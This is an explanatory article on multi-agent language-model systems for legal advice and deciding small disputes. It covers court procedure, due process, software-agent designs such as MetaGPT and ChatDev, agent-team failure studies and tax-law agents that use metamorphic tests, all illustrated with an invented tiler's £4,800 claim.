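# Multi-agent language-model systems for basic legal advice and for deciding simple disputes

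## What a simple dispute is and what a fair decision requires

In a multi-agent language-model system for law, several AI models with different jobs work together on a legal question. One may collect the facts, another look up the rule, another draft an answer and another check the draft. Developers have built such systems to advise people who cannot afford a lawyer, to prepare court papers, and to propose decisions in small disputes. In an earlier attempt to automate legal reasoning, a group at Imperial College London in the 1980s wrote out the British Nationality Act as a logic program, a set of if-then rules that a computer could apply to a person's facts. Such programs handled vague words and disputed facts badly. Language models can work with ordinary prose, which has revived interest in automating legal reasoning.

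A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and draft letters. Its output is plausible but can be false. A false statement presented as fact in a model's output, such as a reference to a court case that does not exist, is usually called a hallucination. An agent is a language model that a developer has set up to pursue a task over several steps, often with tools (such as a database of statutes), a memory of earlier steps and a fixed role. A multi-agent system combines several agents with different roles, which exchange messages or documents to produce one result. Many of these systems follow a standard operating procedure, which is a fixed sequence of steps that determines which agent produces each document and who checks it.

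*LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, matches these parts to the weaknesses of a single model. Look-up tools link an answer to a statute or case that a reader can check, and keep the answer current when the law changes after the model's training. Planning and memory help the system keep track of a long matter. Separate agents check one another's drafts, roughly as colleagues in a law firm do, and a human in the loop (a person who must review or approve the output before it takes effect) carries the final responsibility. These are the intended purposes of the parts, and experiments are needed to show whether extra agents improve the answers. The natural comparison is a single-model baseline, in which one model answers the same question in one call. Human review is also subject to automation bias, which means that reviewers tend to accept a machine's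 output without checking it enough.

### Information, advice and decision

In an invented dispute, a tiler finishes a job and claims the price of £4,800. The customer says £1,500 of the work was defective. Their contract allows a deduction only on "written notice" within 14 days, and the customer complained by text message on day 12. The tiler does not contest the defects or their value, but does contest the notice.

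Legal information is a general statement of the law, such as an explanation on a web page that contracts can set deadlines for complaints. Legal advice applies the law to one person's facts and recommends a course of action, as when a solicitor tells the customer, "your text probably counts, so offer £3,300". A judge adjudicates the dispute by ordering the customer to pay £3,300.

Errors in information, advice and judicial decisions harm different people. An error on a web page can mislead anyone who reads it, though each reader can check elsewhere before acting. Bad advice harms the client, who may pay £1,500 too much or fight a case that was never going to succeed. A judge's error harms the losing party, who may not have wanted the proceedings and cannot ignore the result, because the state will enforce it. This is the main reason the law requires more procedure of a judge than of a website.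 The line between information and advice is easy to cross, though. A chatbot that responds to the facts of a customer's case is giving advice, even if it carries a disclaimer.

### How courts and arbitrators handle small cases

The Civil Justice Council's *The Resolution of Small Claims* (2021) describes people who bring or defend modest money claims without a lawyer as by far the largest group of court users in England and Wales. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 27*, the chapter of the court rules on small claims, covers most claims up to £10,000, with lower limits for personal injury and housing repairs. Each side normally sends the other its documents at least 14 days before the hearing. The hearing is informal. The judge may use any method that seems fair, need not take evidence on oath and may limit cross-examination, but must give reasons for the decision. The winner can recover court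 fees and some expenses but usually not a lawyer's bill, so hiring a lawyer for a £1,500 dispute rarely makes sense.

Most claims never reach that hearing. Under the Ministry of Justice's rules, a defendant has 14 days from service of the particulars of claim (the claimant's statement of the case) to file a defence, or 28 days from the same date if the defendant files an acknowledgment first. If the defendant does not reply, the claimant can ask for a default judgment, which the European e-Justice Portal describes as an order to pay made because the defendant has not answered. HMRC's *DMBM665640*, a page of the British tax authority's debt manual, says that most defendants do nothing within the time allowed, and describes bulk claims in which judgment follows automatically 22 days after issue. The Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports 454,000 County Court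 claims between October and December 2025, compared with 65,000 defended claims and 13,000 trials.

A court enters a default judgment without weighing the evidence. If the customer ignores the claim form, the tiler gets £4,800, even if the text message would have been a good defence to £1,500 of it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the customer received and understood the form. Routine civil justice was partly automatic long before language models, and giving defendants proper notice was already its weak point.

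In a documents-only case, by contrast, someone decides the merits from written submissions and exhibits, without live witnesses. *Part 27* permits this in small claims only if all parties agree. From June 2022 to October 2025, a pilot in six courts removed the requirement for agreement. In its criteria for the pilot, the Ministry of Justice suggested that judges consider documents-only decisions for flight-delay claims, private parking tickets, and other claims up to £1,000 with no significant factual dispute requiring oral evidence.

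The Civil Procedure Rule Committee's *Small Claims Determination on Paper Supporting Data* (2026) covers 612 claims from the pilot, of which 59 per cent concerned flight delays and 27 per cent parking. Parties objected to a paper decision in 288 claims, but a single litigant lodged 92 per cent of the objections. In a sample of 100 claims, a paper decision took 53 minutes on average, against 44 minutes for a hearing in person. The committee warns that the way courts list cases makes these figures unreliable, and it also reports problems with the quality of paper bundles. Still, the pilot offers no sign that skipping the hearing saves judges time. The parties save a journey, but the judge cannot clear up confusion by asking a question and still has to read everything, which is the work a language model might reduce.

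The Civil Procedure Rule Committee's *Proposed Amendment to CPR Part 27 and Practice Direction 27A* (2026) would make the judge's power permanent; the consultation closed on 31 July 2026. Under the draft text, the Committee's *Part 27* (2026), parties would get 21 days' notice of the decision date and could object no later than seven days before it. The judge would then have to reconsider whether paper was suitable and explain the choice to anyone who had objected. The existing rules stop a party from applying to set aside a paper judgment and have the claim heard again, which is reasonable when that party agreed to a decision on paper. The draft would keep this bar while no longer requiring agreement, so someone who wanted a hearing and did not get one would have to seek permission to appeal.

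Arbitration is similar but rests on a contract, in which the parties agree, before or after a dispute arises, that a private decision-maker will settle it. In a documents-only arbitration, the claimant files a statement and exhibits, the other side answers, and the arbitrator reads the file and issues a binding decision, called the award. Courts enforce awards and usually review them only on narrow grounds, mostly procedure and whether the arbitrator had the power to decide, so an award often stands even if the arbitrator misread the contract. The American Arbitration Association built its AI Arbitrator for documents-only cases.

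A dispute is low-complexity when it combines low value, few parties, settled rules, and facts that documents can mostly prove. A dispute can have some of these features without the others. A £900 claim may depend on which of two people is lying, while a million-pound invoice may be beyond argument. The tiler's case has two parties, a modest sum and a short paper trail, but the meaning of its one contested word is not settled.

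Low-value claims can also have high stakes, because £1,500 is the rent for some households. Kate Leader of York University argued that the paper-only pilot was likely to do injustice and that pushing lower-value claims out of court erodes trust in legal institutions, according to Legal Futures' *Paper-only small claims pilot “likely to do injustice” to litigants*.

### What fairness requires

Due process is the fair procedure that a person can demand before a binding decision: notice, a hearing, an impartial decider, reasons and review. The US Supreme Court set out a very full version in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), for people about to lose welfare payments. They had a right to timely notice with reasons, and to a hearing where they could speak, present evidence, confront hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. The decider had to be impartial, rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from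 the hearing, and state the reasons and evidence behind the result.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c*, 1976), the Court declined to extend all of that to disability benefits. George Eldridge had received benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to tell him that his disability appeared to have ended and to explain why. He wrote back to disagree, but the agency did not change its view and his payments stopped. He could get a hearing only afterwards, and he argued that he should have had one first.

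The Court held that the procedure due depends on three factors. The first is the private interest at stake. The second is the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, together with the probable value of extra safeguards. The third is the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

On the first factor, the Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on need, so a wrongful cut-off would usually do less harm. It conceded that the wait for a decision after a hearing exceeded a year. On the second factor, it thought routine medical reports were well suited to a decision on paper, whereas welfare cases often depend on whether a witness is truthful. Eldridge could also see his file, learn the agency's provisional reasons and answer them. His supporters pointed to how often appeals succeeded, but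 the rates before the Court ranged from 3.3 to 58.6 per cent depending on what was counted, and claimants could add new evidence during the process. On the third factor, hearings on demand would cost money, as would paying benefits in the meantime. The Court ruled against Eldridge. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, noted that Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession.

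One can read the test as arithmetic, although the Court did not write it that way and warned that cost alone does not decide the matter. An extra safeguard is worth having when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where p₀ is the chance of a wrong decision without the safeguard, p₁ the chance with it, L the loss from a wrong decision and C the cost of the safeguard. Suppose a hearing would cut the chance of error over the tiler's £1,500 from 10 to 5 per cent. The expected gain is £75, which buys very little of a judge's day. This is roughly why small cases get thin procedure, and why cheap machine checking is attractive. But the sum puts the same figure on £1,500 whether the loser is a building firm or a family behind on its rent. The Court also measured the risk of error over the general run of cases, not the rare exceptions, so a person with an unusual case gets the procedure that suits the usual ones.

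*Mathews* concerns what a government must do before it takes something away. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights also covers ordinary civil disputes between private people. It guarantees everyone a fair and public hearing, without undue delay, before an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), a summary of the case law by the Court's registry, a tribunal can sometimes decide on the written file alone, for instance when no one's credibility is in doubt and the file is enough for a fair decision, or when the legal questions are narrow. The small value of a claim does not by itself excuse a court from explaining why it refused a hearing. In *Pönkä v. Estonia* (2016), a court used a simplified procedure for small claims and refused a hearing without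 giving reasons, and the European Court found a breach.

The duty to give reasons matters even more for software that drafts decisions. Reasons show the parties that someone has heard their case, and they let the loser use an appeal. A court need not answer every argument, but it must reply specifically and expressly to a point that decides the outcome. A judgment for £4,800 that never mentioned the text message would fail that standard, even if it were well written.

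Parties who choose arbitration give up part of this protection, within limits. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), the Court found a breach because the Court of Arbitration for Sport had held no public hearing on a skater's contested doping penalty. The skater had to accept arbitration to compete. *Mathews* and Article 6 predate language models, but separate statutes now limit automated decisions.

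### Working the tiler's case

Law students learn to set out an answer in four steps, known as IRAC: issue, rule, application and conclusion. The issue is the question that decides the case. The rule is the law or contract term that governs it. The application fits the facts to each part of the rule, and the conclusion follows.

**Issue.** May the customer deduct £1,500 on the strength of a text message from day 12?

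**Rule.** The contract allows a deduction only on three conditions: there is a notice, it is in writing, and it is given within 14 days.

**Application.** The message on day 12 was in time, and it told the tiler what was wrong, so it was a notice. The harder question is whether a text message counts as "written". The customer can argue that it does, because the tiler could read the text, keep it and produce it later. That serves the clause's evident purpose of securing a prompt complaint that nobody can deny afterwards. The tiler can argue that a contract that insists on formality may mean a letter, especially if another clause gives a postal address for notices. An adjudicator would read the rest of the contract and look at how the two had communicated during the job. If they had agreed the colour of the grout and the start date by text, that would support the customer's reading.

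**Conclusion.** If a text counts as written notice, the award is £4,800 − £1,500 = £3,300. If it does not, the award is £4,800.

The example leaves out consumer law, which in many countries would let a judge ask whether such a clause binds a private customer at all. A system that did not check this would have made its mistake in identifying the rule, before interpreting the word "written".

Setting the answer out this way makes errors easier to find. If the customer had sent the text on day 15, the award would be £4,800 whatever one thinks about text messages, and a system that still answered £3,300 would have mishandled the deadline. The layout is weaker evidence of how the system reached its answer. A language model can misread a clause or invent a precedent and still fill in all four headings, and a reader who checks only that the conclusion follows from the application will miss both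 errors.

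## MetaGPT and ChatDev, agents organised as a software company

If a legal answer has separate steps, a developer can give each one to a different agent. Programmers first tried this approach on software development. In 2023 two research groups published MetaGPT and ChatDev, systems in which language models fill the jobs of a small software company. The user types one line describing a program, and the agents write the code.

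### MetaGPT's production line

*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) sets up five roles: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality assurance engineer, who tests the result. Each agent has a written profile with a name, a goal, constraints and tools. For example, the product manager agent can search the web and the engineer agent can run code. A standard operating procedure fixes the order in which the five agents work.

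MetaGPT's worked example starts from a request for a Python program that lets the user draw an image. The product manager agent expands the request into a requirements document with goals, short statements of what a user wants to do, a survey of competing products and a list of requirements. The architect agent uses that document to produce a design that specifies the files to write, the data each part holds and the calls between parts. The project manager agent turns the design into a task list, with one task per code file. The engineer agent writes the files. The QA agent then writes unit tests, which are small programs that run one piece of the code and compare the result with the expected one.

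Hong and colleagues made the agents exchange documents in fixed formats because free conversation can distort a message with each retelling. Each agent publishes its documents in a shared message pool instead of sending them directly to other agents, and subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs. The architect agent, for example, subscribes to the requirements and can ignore test reports. An agent starts work once all the documents it depends on are in the pool.

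However, the sample documents for the drawing program do not match one another. The requirements document describes a colour meter that reports the colour under the mouse pointer. The architect agent then designs a colour meter and, under a heading for anything unclear, writes that the requirement is clear. Hong and colleagues may have mixed documents from two runs, since their final screenshot shows a drawing program. But a production line allows this kind of error, because every agent can follow the document it receives, in the right format, after that document has stopped matching the request. The sample tests would not catch the error either. They check that a colour picker starts at black and returns a colour after the test has set it, so a program that could not draw a line would pass.

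In early versions of MetaGPT, the agents reviewed code only by reading it, and they overlooked errors. Hong and colleagues therefore added executable feedback. The engineer agent writes and runs unit tests, compares any error with the earlier documents, corrects the code and runs it again, up to three retries.

Using GPT-4, MetaGPT solved 85.9 per cent of the tasks in HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, at the first attempt. Hong and colleagues compared this with the 67 per cent that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4 alone. In an appendix, they ran GPT-4 on the same problems themselves and got averages between 72.4 and 81.2 per cent, depending only on the prompt and on how they extracted the code from the reply. MetaGPT's lead over the best of those averages is 4.7 points, and they measured a gain of 4.2 points from executable feedback. On this benchmark, most of the advantage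 over a well-prompted single model seems to come from running the code, and very little from the division into roles.

HumanEval problems are single functions, which leave little work to divide among a team. Roles mattered more when Hong and colleagues asked for whole programs. A lone engineer agent scored 1 out of 4 on whether its code ran and needed ten manual corrections, while four roles together scored 4 and needed 2.5. The comparison covers only two tasks, so it suggests that roles can help but gives little idea of how much.

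### ChatDev's paired conversations

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) organises its software company around the conversation between agents that MetaGPT avoids. A "chat chain" divides the work into design, coding and testing, and divides those phases into five subtasks. In each subtask, an instructor agent, such as a code reviewer, makes requests, and an assistant agent, such as a programmer, proposes solutions. The exchange ends when two successive revisions leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. Only the agreed solution goes on to the next phase, which keeps the text short enough for the model to handle but means that agents in that phase don't see the earlier discussion.

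Vague instructions tend to produce incomplete or invented code, so ChatDev briefly reverses the roles. Before answering, the assistant agent asks the instructor agent for a missing detail, such as the exact name of an external library. Qian and colleagues call this communicative dehallucination.

Qian and colleagues tested ChatDev with GPT-3.5 on 1,200 short software descriptions. About 88 per cent of its programs ran, compared with 41 per cent for MetaGPT and 36 per cent for GPT-Engineer, a single-agent system. When they removed the role descriptions from the prompts, the share of ChatDev's programs that ran fell to 58 per cent. Their overall quality score is the product of the share of programs without placeholder code, the share that run, and the textual similarity between the request and the code. None of these directly measures whether the program does what the user wanted. They considered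 the method better suited to prototypes than to complex real applications.

Each group ranked its own system above the other's. Hong and colleagues gave MetaGPT 3.75 out of 4 for executability and ChatDev 2.25. The groups used different models, tasks and scoring, so their results do not show which design was better. A later retest, *E2Edev* (2025), found that both systems lost information when one agent passed work to another. ChatDev's coding agent received general guidance without the detailed requirements and did not implement some of them. Nearly 30 per cent of MetaGPT's outputs did not use the required function names. The retest also found that agent teams misread requirements less often than a single model, but got more of the fine details wrong as the chain of messages grew.

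### How agent teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied such breakdowns systematically in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, using traces, the complete logs of what the agents wrote and did in a run. Human experts first read about 150 traces and noted failures without a fixed list of categories. They then refined their definitions until people labelling the same traces independently agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). After checking a language model's labels against the human ones, the researchers used the model to label all 1,642 traces from seven systems, including MetaGPT and ChatDev.

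The result is a taxonomy of 14 failure modes in three groups. System design issues made up 44.2 per cent of the failures. These include disobeying the task description, repeating finished steps and not recognising when to stop. Misalignment between agents made up 32.3 per cent, for example when an agent guesses instead of asking for clarification, ignores another agent's input, or acts against its stated reasoning. The remaining 23.5 per cent were verification failures, in which the system stopped too early or checked the result incompletely or wrongly.

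The last share probably understates how much verification matters, because a good final check would also catch many errors that began elsewhere. In one example from Cemri and colleagues, ChatDev produced a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess. The agents had checked that the code was valid, but not that it played the game. When Cemri and colleagues improved ChatDev's role instructions, its success rate on their programming tasks rose by 9.4 percentage points. Adding a check against the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. They concluded that fixing the remaining failures would take deeper changes than better prompts.

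### When a team beats one agent

By 2026 researchers were comparing looser arrangements than the software company of 2023. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares a single agent working at a command line with a pair in which one agent plans and the other executes. The planner helped weaker models modestly, but the single agent stayed competitive and cost less. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), teams of coding agents organised themselves through messages and shared files. With eight agents on message-heavy work, requiring them to use the files cut the text they generated by about 42 per cent. This supports MetaGPT's use of shared documents, although the same rule added cost when each agent simply continued the previous one's work.

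In coding, teams now seem to have only a small and uneven advantage over single agents. Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, found that single agents reviewed and corrected code about as well as teams, and sometimes better. *DrugCoding* (2026), a study of programming for drug discovery, reports average scores of 97.35 per cent for a team and 96.79 per cent for one agent across seven model configurations. The difference varied widely by model. Using a team raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 92.16 to 98.40 per cent, but the single agent did better with three other models.

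In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) investigated which tasks suit a team by comparing one agent with four kinds of team. They tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, using the same tools and instructions and roughly equal computing budgets. On financial research, a team with a coordinating agent raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. Its members could search different sources at the same time. On planning how to craft objects in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. One agent looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third crafted the object, but only the third agent's work was necessary.

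Teams also did 2 to 15 per cent worse at fixing real software faults, though the samples had only 20 tasks per combination. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. That threshold deserves little weight, because their statistical model explains only 37 per cent of the variation in results and the newest language models they tested were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the general pattern fits the later coding results.

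They also report that teams without a checking coordinator amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with one. Those figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The proportion of tasks that failed rose much less, to between 1.1 and 1.3 times that of a single agent.

Many published gains also rest on an unequal comparison, because a team makes many model calls and the single model only one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, puts a number on the difference. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and each agent reads the others' latest messages. The debate then uses as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) as

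KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate single answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, that is 20 answers. A fairer opponent for the debate is therefore one model that answers repeatedly and takes a majority vote. Across nine studies, 53 of the 123 comparisons in which a team had beaten a single answer showed no advantage over repeated sampling. In one of those studies a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a plain vote among five answers 74.7 per cent.

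Discussion can even lower accuracy. Let p be the share of agents that start with the right answer, a the chance that a round of discussion corrects a wrong agent, and b the chance that it talks a right agent out of its answer. The expected change in one round is

(1 − p)a − pb,

which is negative whenever p is greater than a/(a + b). If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, the threshold is two thirds. Agents that start at 80 per cent accuracy fall to 76 per cent after one round. The formula treats a and b as fixed, which real discussions need not respect, but it shows how a team can lose by talking even when its members correct mistakes more readily than they introduce them.

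Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves a result that matters for legal use. Call the right answer Y, the material that every agent receives S, the material that only single agents receive X₁ to Xₖ, and the transcript of their discussion H. Write I for the amount of information one thing carries about another. Then

if I(Y; X₁, …, Xₖ | S) = 0, then I(Y; H | S) = 0.

If the agents have no relevant material beyond what they all share, their discussion adds no information about the answer. It may still help a model use the shared material better, but more samples or a longer chain of reasoning from one model can do that too.

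### The tiler's dispute on the production line

The software roles transfer fairly naturally to the tiler's £4,800 claim.

| Software stage | Legal counterpart | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | List of issues: was there a notice, was it written, and was it within 14 days? | Both parties can point out a missing issue |
| Design | Applicable rules: the deduction clause, any other clause on notices, and consumer law | A database can confirm that a statute exists and show its wording |
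| Code | Draft decision for £3,300 or £4,800 | A program can check the dates and the subtraction |
| Testing and review | The losing party's objections | A person must weigh them |

*MASLegalBench* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division of labour for legal questions. A coordinating model splits up the question, passes the parts to agents for facts, rules, application and common sense, then combines their answers. The questions, facts and rules all come from published reports of British data-protection cases, so the experiment tests reasoning from material that is already organised. The tiler and the customer are more likely to send a few photographs and a long thread of text messages.

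Suppose the drafting agent proposes £3,300. A review agent can then take the tiler's side and argue that "written" means a letter, and the drafting agent has to answer that argument or change the result. This is a sensible use of the review role, but ChatDev passes only the solution to the next phase. Its design would have to change to pass on the reasons as well, because a legal decision has to include them.

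The first serious mismatch is that legal drafting has no equivalent of compiling or running code to find errors. If an engineer agent uses a name it has not defined, the code stops with an error message when it reaches that line. The message does not depend on any model's opinion, and the agent can correct the mistake and try again within seconds. If a drafting agent reads "written" too narrowly, the draft is still grammatical and its subtraction is still correct, so no error appears. A second agent built on the same model may well share the misreading. An appeal might correct it months later, but few people will pay for one over £1,500, and an arbitral award may stand despite the error. Final decisions are also supposed to stay as they are, whereas a software company can repair a faulty program after release. Much of MetaGPT's lead on HumanEval came from running the code, so a legal agent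 system that copies the roles without an equivalent check leaves out the more useful part of the design.

Programs can check for some legal errors automatically. They can confirm that day 12 falls within 14 days, that £4,800 minus £1,500 is £3,300, that a cited case exists and that a quotation matches the contract. A metamorphic test changes the input in a known way and checks that the output changes as it should. For example, it can move the text message to day 15 and check whether the deduction disappears. Developers should build all of these checks because they take little effort and catch real mistakes, but the checks cannot settle what "written" means.

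Questions can also fall between two roles. In one test in *When Agents Coordinate*, eight agents each performed one step of a calculation. Every run failed over a rounding rule that lay between two of them, which the agents discussed each time but never settled. Similarly, in the tiler's case, the agent listing issues may leave consumer law to the agent finding rules, which looks only for law on the issues it receives. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches the three groups of failure in Cemri and colleagues' taxonomy to three places for an outside check: the instructions for each role, the handovers, and the criteria for calling the work complete. Here, someone has to assign the consumer-law question to a named agent, compare the list of issues with what both parties wrote, and reject any draft that omits the question.

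Software also has users who mostly want the same thing as its developers. When a request is vague, ChatDev's assistant agent asks for the missing detail, and Cemri and colleagues count not asking as an error. In a dispute, the people who can supply the detail are opponents. If an agent asks only the customer what "written" meant, it gets a partisan answer, and fairness requires that the tiler be able to see it and reply. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) revisits their taxonomy of failures for agents that act for different people and hold private information. Some conduct then counts as loyalty to one person and failure towards another. For instance, an agent advising the tiler may properly decline to volunteer an argument that helps the customer, although an agent drafting a neutral decision should look for it.

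For the same reason, a review agent playing the tiler is a poor substitute for asking the tiler. It reads the same file as the drafting agent, so, by the information result above, their exchange can test the draft but cannot add evidence. The tiler may have an earlier message, not in the file, in which both sides agreed to send complaints by post. The customer may have the tiler's reply to the text on day 12, promising to come back and fix the defects. The agents can use either message only after a party has had the chance to produce it.

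## Tax-law agents that turn statutes into tested code

Tax law is easier to turn into code than most law because so many of its rules calculate an amount. Agents can write the rules as a program, run it on invented taxpayers and look for results that cannot be right. *An LLM Agentic Approach for Legal-Critical Software* (Gogani-Khiabani, Saha and colleagues, 2025) presents Synedrion, a system of this kind for US federal income tax.

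### From tax guidance to Python

Synedrion has five agents, with roles much like MetaGPT's except that a tax expert agent reads the source text. This agent works largely from guides that the US Internal Revenue Service writes for taxpayers, so officials have already done some of the interpreting. The agent turns the text into a structured file that lists income thresholds and rates for each filing status. An automatic check rejects a malformed file, such as one with a threshold but no rate, and the agent tries again. The agent also writes a specification for each function the program needs, with inputs, outputs, calculation steps and unusual cases.

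A coder agent then writes the function in Python. A senior coder agent checks the function and, if it doesn't meet the specification, sends comments to another coder agent, which revises it. The functions look up rates in the file, so when rates change, only the file needs updating.

Testing the program is harder because someone would have to work out the right tax for many taxpayers, which is the legal work the program was supposed to do. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. Metamorphic tests avoid it by comparing the program's results for similar taxpayers, so nobody needs to know the right tax for any of them. For example, if two taxpayers differ only in that one is blind, the blind taxpayer must not owe more, because US law gives blind people a larger deduction.

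But comparing two taxpayers can miss a serious error. In one example from Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues, a single person pays 10 per cent on the first $11,600 of income and 12 per cent on the next slice, so the tax on $20,000 is $2,168. A faulty program that charges 12 per cent on everything gives $2,400. It still charges more to people who earn more, so it passes a test that checks only for that.

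Synedrion's fifth agent, the metamorphic agent, therefore compares three taxpayers and looks at how fast the tax rises. Let F(x) be the tax on income x. The agent picks a base income x₀, an income x₁ at the edge of a tax bracket and an income x₂ beyond it, and calculates

R₁ = (F(x₁) − F(x₀)) / (x₁ − x₀) and R₂ = (F(x₂) − F(x₀)) / (x₂ − x₀).

One test uses incomes of $35,000, $40,525 and $48,000, with a tax rate that rises from 12 to 22 per cent at $40,525. R₁, the average rate on income between $35,000 and $40,525, is 12 per cent. R₂, the average rate on income between $35,000 and $48,000, is 17.75 per cent. A program that applies a flat rate gives the same figure for both, so it fails the test. The agent reports the incomes and results as a counterexample, and the senior coder agent repairs the function. Other tests check that a benefit grows in proportion where it should and stops growing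 at its cap.

The test only requires R₂ to be larger than R₁, so a program that used 24 per cent instead of 22 would pass. A language model also writes the test cases, and it can misread the tax guide in the same way as the tax expert agent.

### How much the team and the tests added

Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues set six tasks, from basic tax brackets to retirement payments with early-withdrawal penalties. They generated ten programs for each combination of model and method, and tested them on cases derived from their own hand-written program for the 2021 tax year. On the retirement task, the ten programs passed the following average percentages of test cases, with the worst program's score in brackets.

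| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, prompted to reason first | 9 (0) | 14 (9) | 31 (15) |
| Team without metamorphic tests | 62 (45) | 83 (72) | 85 (78) |
| Team with two-taxpayer tests | 68 (55) | 86 (83) | 90 (86) |
| Team with three-taxpayer tests | 75 (69) | 93 (88) | 95 (93) |

Two Llama models, working alone, passed none of the cases on this task. The small GPT-4o-mini did better in a team than the larger models did alone. Metamorphic tests helped most with the worst programs, but most of the average gain came before any of this testing. Gogani-Khiabani and colleagues credit much of that gain to the tax expert agent, although their comparison adds the agent and the senior coder together, so it cannot separate their effects. The team also used far more tokens, about 111,000 on this task and 450,000 with the three-taxpayer tests. On the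 easier task of itemised deductions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone averaged 98 per cent, the same as its team.

Multiple agents are less necessary with newer models. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, asked GPT-6 to work out US tax returns for 2025 directly, and it got 38 per cent of them entirely right, or 66 per cent with web search. When it translated the tax forms and their instructions into a program in one pass, the program got 95 per cent right. After GPT-6 revised the program using errors on worked example returns, the program got them all right. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95 per cent with ordinary debugging, but 85 per cent when errors were sent back line by line. The useful step seems to be writing the rules as code and testing the code against known answers, which one model can do.

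The known answers used to check generated code can be wrong too. Han and colleagues compared 50 generated functions with the reference versions and found seven that gave different results for some input. Six of these differences were the model's errors. The seventh was an error in the reference program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

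### A formal vocabulary between the statute and the answer

Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), in *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, wanted lawyers to be able to inspect the steps between a statute and a result. Their system, SOLAR, first builds a reusable model of the law. One agent lists the statute's concepts, such as taxpayer and surviving spouse, while another extracts its rules as if-then statements. An integration agent merges the concepts and rules, a validation agent checks the merged version for consistency, and a coding agent writes a function that calculates the tax. When the system gets a training example wrong, a judge agent decides whether the vocabulary of concepts or the code is at fault and sends the faulty part back for repair.

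SOLAR then applies the model to individual cases. In one, Alice's husband Bob died in January 2017, she keeps a home for their son, and she earned $236,422 in 2019. An agent translates the story into the fixed vocabulary, stating that Alice has a deceased spouse and maintains a household for a dependant. A solver, a conventional logic program, derives that Alice is a surviving spouse. The tax function subtracts a deduction of $24,000, applies the rates for married couples and returns the correct tax of $62,000.42.

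The inspection points let a reader who knows US tax law spot a gap in this example. Surviving spouse status lasts only two years after the year of the death, but neither the extracted statements nor the inference includes the year Bob died. A metamorphic test that moved his death to 2010 would show whether SOLAR had left out the time limit.

Sadowski and Chudziak tested the second stage on 96 cases from SARA, a set of US tax problems, using a single model of the law that OpenAI's o1 had built. Language models without extended reasoning averaged 18.8 per cent when they answered directly, 58.3 per cent when they wrote code for each case, and 76.4 per cent with SOLAR. The gain over code was under three percentage points for three of the six models that could run SOLAR, and most of the remaining gain came from DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5. The two reasoning models did worse with SOLAR than when they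 answered directly: o4-mini fell from 91.7 to 87.5 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 82.3 to 77.1.

The scoring was also generous, since any answer within 10 per cent of the right one counted. In Alice's case, a bill could have been wrong by more than $6,000 and still passed. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), which supplied the returns Han and colleagues used to evaluate their programs, counts a return as correct only if every line it checks matches.

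A formal model seems to help when the facts and rules are new. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) changed the numbers in both the SARA cases and the tax rules. Averaged over twelve models, the share of tax calculations answered exactly right fell from 58 to 50 per cent when the models worked alone, and from 83 to 80 per cent when they only translated the facts and a solver applied rules that people had written. On questions about legal categories that needed no arithmetic, though, the models usually did better answering directly.

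SOLAR's most instructive failure concerned a taxpayer with four itemised deductions worth $9,582 in total. The vocabulary had no term for itemised deductions, so the agent left them out of the facts and the tax came out too high. Similarly, if the vocabulary for the tiler's £4,800 claim lacked the word "consumer", an agent would miss the consumer-law question, however clearly the customer's papers raised it.

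### Three tests for the tiler's claim

The same method works on a draft decision. Each of these tests changes the tiler's file and compares the two awards.

1. **Names.** Exchange the parties' names throughout the file, leaving the tiler as the tiler and the customer as the customer. The award must not change.
2. **Defects.** Replace the text message with a signed letter on day 12, so that the notice is clearly valid. Then raise the agreed cost of the defects from £1,500 to £1,600. The award must fall by exactly £100, from £3,300 to £3,200.
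3. **Deadline.** Move the text message from day 12 to day 15. The award must not fall, because a later notice cannot help the customer.

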